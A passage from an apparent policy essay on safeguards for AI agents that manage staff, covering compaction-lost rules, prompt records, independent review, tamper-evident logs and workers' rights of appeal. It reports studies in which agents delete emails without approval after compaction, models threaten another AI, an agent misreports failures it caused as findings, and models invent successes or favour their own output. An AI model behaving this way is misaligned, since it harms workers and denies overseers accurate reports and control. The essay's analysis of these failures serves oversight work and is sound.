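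The system that warned the warehouse picker had no data on her broken scanner. A what-if query would not help with a scoring model that has no field for scanner faults. With an agent, a reviewer could add a sentence about the scanner and run the case again.

### Rules that drop out of the agent's memory

The right to notice depends on the system applying the rules a worker has read. An agent can stop applying a rule that nobody has changed, because a language model can take in only so much text at once. When the record of the agent's work gets too long, software replaces it with a summary, which is called compaction. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) explains that the agent's goal and progress survive because it can reread its files. A rule that was only in the replaced text is lost if the summary omits it.

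In an experiment in *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026), an agent tidying an email inbox had to get the user's approval before deleting anything. In 100 sessions, it never broke this rule before its context was compacted into a summary, but it deleted emails without approval afterwards in 30 of them. In 28 of those 30 sessions, the summary had left out the rule. When the researchers repeated the rule after compaction, the number of sessions with unauthorised deletions fell to 13.

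*Governance Decay* (2026) reports that policies disappeared in the same way across seven families of models. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a test in which summaries kept an average of 17% of users' constraints, while storing the constraints separately preserved most of them. At work, such a constraint might be an instruction never to schedule an employee on the afternoons he has dialysis.

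The fix is to keep policies in fixed, dated versions outside the agent's working text and load the current version before each decision. An agent could propose a new rule, but only a person could publish it, and it would apply only from the date of publication. Each warning would identify the version in force when the conduct happened.

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* treats the claim that an agent followed a policy as undecidable if the record lacks a required field. In a disciplinary case, the worker should get the benefit of the doubt, since the employer chose how to keep the record. Dated versions would not settle every dispute, though. If an agent had long let lateness pass, as Luna did, the employee would also need a record of the times it did not enforce the rule.

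The inbox agent still broke the rule in 13 sessions after a reminder, so serious actions need a firmer safeguard. Software outside the agent can block a dismissal or pay cut until a person approves it. *Auditable Agents* (2026) found that automatic checks before each action add less than ten milliseconds, though the person's approval will take longer.

Corrections can also fail to reach an agent's memory. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes tests in which agents that only added new entries to memory performed worse than agents with no memory once earlier facts had reversed. Removing the outdated entries kept the agents accurate. An employer that withdraws a warning should therefore delete it from the agent's working memory instead of adding a note. The log can keep both versions for a reviewer.

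The same paper reports that summarised memories can keep a claim but lose the limits on how the agent may use it. This happened in 48 of 49 tested combinations of models and memory systems. A supervisor's message that someone "may have been late, please check" could become a plain record of lateness. Labelling each stored memory with how much authority it carried stopped the resulting unauthorised actions.

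### Whoever writes the prompts

Human review offers little protection if the reviewer also steered the agent, as happened with Luna at Andon Labs. The Next Web notes that every important decision Luna has made so far followed a human prompt.

An agent's conduct can depend on the role its instructions give it. In 2026 Compassion in Machine Learning, a research group, put AI models in an office scenario where another AI politely refused a small task. Four models from companies other than Anthropic threatened the other AI's existence in 109 of 240 conversations when their instructions cast them as its peer, and in 166 of 240 when their instructions cast them as its manager. The two Anthropic models tested almost never made such threats in the study's default scenario. Models may treat people more gently than they treat other AIs, but the result shows how much an employer might change an agent's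 conduct through instructions that the staff never see.

An agent's instructions can affect a worker without mentioning her. If an employer tells an agent to keep wages below 15% of sales, the agent may cut the shop assistant's hours and explain that trade was slow. She would need to see the agent's standing instructions and any message that led to the decision. *From Goals to Aspects, Revisited* (2026) proposes audit records that link each action to the request that triggered it.

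In a chain of shops, an agent's instructions may come from another agent. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends recording which agent called which, the task, the authorisation, the time and the outcome. If a head-office agent told a branch agent to cut 50 hours from the rota, a reviewer could use these records to trace the cut to the person who set the target.

Prompt records would also help workers hold human managers to account. Participants in *When Your Boss Is an AI Bot* (2025), a study of agents that imitate a particular manager, imagined asking the agent to explain past decisions and using its memory to expose inconsistencies. The agent's answers might be no more faithful than those in Young's tests, so the original messages would be better evidence.

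The reviewer must come from outside the chain of people who instructed the agent. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) calls for a second review within a set time, by impartial reviewers whose access to the record the company cannot revoke. A retailer could use a manager from another region or, preferably, a panel that includes someone chosen by staff. In a small café, the owner may be the only person available and may also have written the prompts, so an outside arbitrator or tribunal would have to review the decision.

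Even an independent reviewer can make mistakes. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) points out that when a human has the final say, contesting the decision also requires understanding how that human used the software's recommendation. A worker should therefore get the reviewer's reasons as well as the agent's log.

### An agent that judges its own work

Employers may also use an agent to rate the quality of people's work or to answer their appeals. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six recent models on tasks from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. The models also preferred their own output to better human work.

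An AI manager with that tendency would be a poor judge of an employee who improved on something it had written, such as a product description. The right to correct inaccurate data would not help her, because a low quality rating is a judgement that she may be unable to prove false. A right to human review would help only if the reviewer looked at the work itself and not just the agent's score.

In Epoch's previous round of tests, described in *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), GPT-6 Astra made another kind of mistake while running a pilot experiment on other AI models. It set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer, and then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. The picker's case is very similar, because a fault in the equipment was treated as the picker's fault.

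These two results justify a rule that an agent may not decide an appeal against its own decision. Neither comes from appraising staff, so they do not show how often an AI manager would misjudge people. Where an agent rates work that competes with its own, people should grade a sample without knowing who produced each piece. An employer could also test the agent on 50 pairs of work, each with a human version and the agent's own, in which several people had preferred the human version. An agent that chose its own version in 30 of them should not rate anyone on that task.

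The employer would have to repeat the test with each new model, and some models may pass. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task from its evaluation because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt.

The agent could also have an explicit way to report that it may have caused a problem itself. In Compassion in Machine Learning's scenario, two models invented a success in at least 20 of 30 conversations when they had no option to report failure. When they had that option, one never invented a success and the other did once. Admitting a mistake that hurt an employee is a different task, so the result may not carry over, but the option would take almost no effort to add.

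### Who keeps the records

Logs are weak evidence if the employer can edit them. *Auditable Agents* describes records in which each entry contains a code calculated from the entry before it, so changing an old entry breaks the chain. But an employer could rebuild the whole chain or never record an event. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* therefore calls for a checkpoint held by another party and a comparison with a record that the agent does not write.

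A works council or union could hold the checkpoint, which can be a short code that reveals nothing about the log's contents. The log could be checked against door or till records. If the till records show that a shop assistant was serving customers at 9:02, the agent's log entry that she was absent until 9:30 is wrong.

Workers may also need to combine their records, as the Uber drivers in the Oxford study did. Binns and colleagues warn that the categories in Uber's files are likely to reflect the company's interests, so they designed the study with drivers and organisers, who helped choose its questions. *FairFare* (2025) presents a tool that gathers ride data from drivers for labour organisers, and *FareShare* (2025) presents one for estimating the wages drivers lose through deactivation.

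Such tools help where companies refuse access, but *FairFare* notes that asking people to produce and maintain data can burden them. If representatives had a right to get the data directly from the employer in a usable format, workers might not have to collect screenshots.

### Before the decision or after it

Reviewing every decision in advance would remove much of the reason to use an agent. In a branch with 40 staff, checking 200 shifts a week at five minutes each would take almost 17 hours, and the reviewer would probably stop reading carefully well before the end. Reviewing decisions only afterwards is too late for someone who has lost her job. It is most practical to have a person decide beforehand on dismissals, suspensions, pay cuts and anything that sets off the hours trigger, and to let workers contest the rest afterwards.

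Suspensive effect should apply to the same serious decisions, so a worker who contested a dismissal would stay in the job until an independent reviewer had decided. In a credible case of violence or drunkenness, the employer could send her home immediately but would keep paying her. A person would have to confirm this paid suspension within a day, and it would lapse after a week unless the reviewer extended it. A risk score alone should not justify this exception.

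The cost of continued pay depends mostly on how quickly the platform completes its reviews. The detector in the earlier example flagged about 145 of a platform's 10,000 workers each month. If each earned €80 a day, paying all of them during a three-day review would cost €34,800, or about €3.50 for every worker on the platform. A review lasting 12 working days would raise the cost to €139,200. About 45 of the people paid would be guilty, which is a drawback, but the expense would give the platform a strong reason to finish quickly.

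Suspensive effect is harder to apply to hours, because the agent may already have given the assistant's shifts to colleagues. Taking them back at once would harm those colleagues instead. It would be fairer to restore her usual hours from the next rota and, if she won, to pay her for the hours she had lost.

### Whether workers should have a veto

An advisory veto lets staff object but leaves the employer free to proceed. It works when both sides want the same thing, as when the Stockholm baristas corrected their agent, Mona, but it is much weaker when accepting the objection would cost the employer money. A binding veto solves that problem but causes the delays that German employers complain about.

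The case for a binding veto is strongest for decisions about the agent's general powers, such as whether it may use cameras for discipline or issue warnings. These decisions affect everyone and seldom have to be made the same day. Arbitration could settle a deadlock, as it does in Germany.

A vote by colleagues would not be an impartial review of an individual worker's dismissal, because they may dislike her or hope to take over her shifts. Their evidence should still count, since they may know, for example, that a scanner was broken. A worker should also be able to refuse an instruction she reasonably thinks is dangerous until a person has answered her.

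### A person to call

Experiments have found mixed reactions to AI managers. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes one online experiment in which people performed similarly under AI and human managers and found them equally fair. In five other studies, some with a manager based on the older model GPT-3, participants reported lower status and more negative emotions under algorithmic management.

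Workers need a human contact, whatever they think of AI, because an agent can go offline, as Luna did, and even a working one may not reverse a decision. A worker disputing tomorrow's shift needs someone who can pause the agent's decision today, not just pass messages back to the agent. One person could cover several branches, as long as somebody was available whenever people were working.

### The objections on cost and privacy

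Small employers will object that they can't afford panels, logs and reviewers. Some of this expense falls on the supplier, which can build logging and automatic blocks once for all its customers. The human work is harder to reduce, but an employer that installs an agent saves on supervisors, and it seems reasonable to spend part of that saving on someone who can correct the agent. A shop too small to do so could use an outside reviewer, or limit the agent to stock and rotas and have a person handle discipline.

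Running a decision 20 times to test it costs about 20 times as much in computing as running it once. That should be affordable for a contested warning but wasteful for every rota, so a right to what-if tests could be limited to decisions serious enough for full review.

Privacy is a more difficult objection, because a log of everything an agent receives may include colleagues' messages, customers' complaints and images of people on their breaks. *FareShare* notes that platforms already cite privacy and trade secrets when they restrict access to data. Privacy is a good reason to protect a colleague who told the agent about harassment, but not to withhold a worker's own attendance record from her.

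The worker could receive the material about herself with other people's names removed, and the independent reviewer could see the full record. The reviewer would have to tell her enough about the accusation for her to answer it, even if that made the source easier to guess. Trade secrets could go to the reviewer on the same terms.

Employers should not use a duty to keep logs as an excuse to monitor workers more. An employer would need to keep only what the agent used for a decision, such as the image that led to a warning, and could delete the rest of the day's footage. Once the time for an appeal had passed, the employer could delete the image too, unless the warning still counted against the worker.
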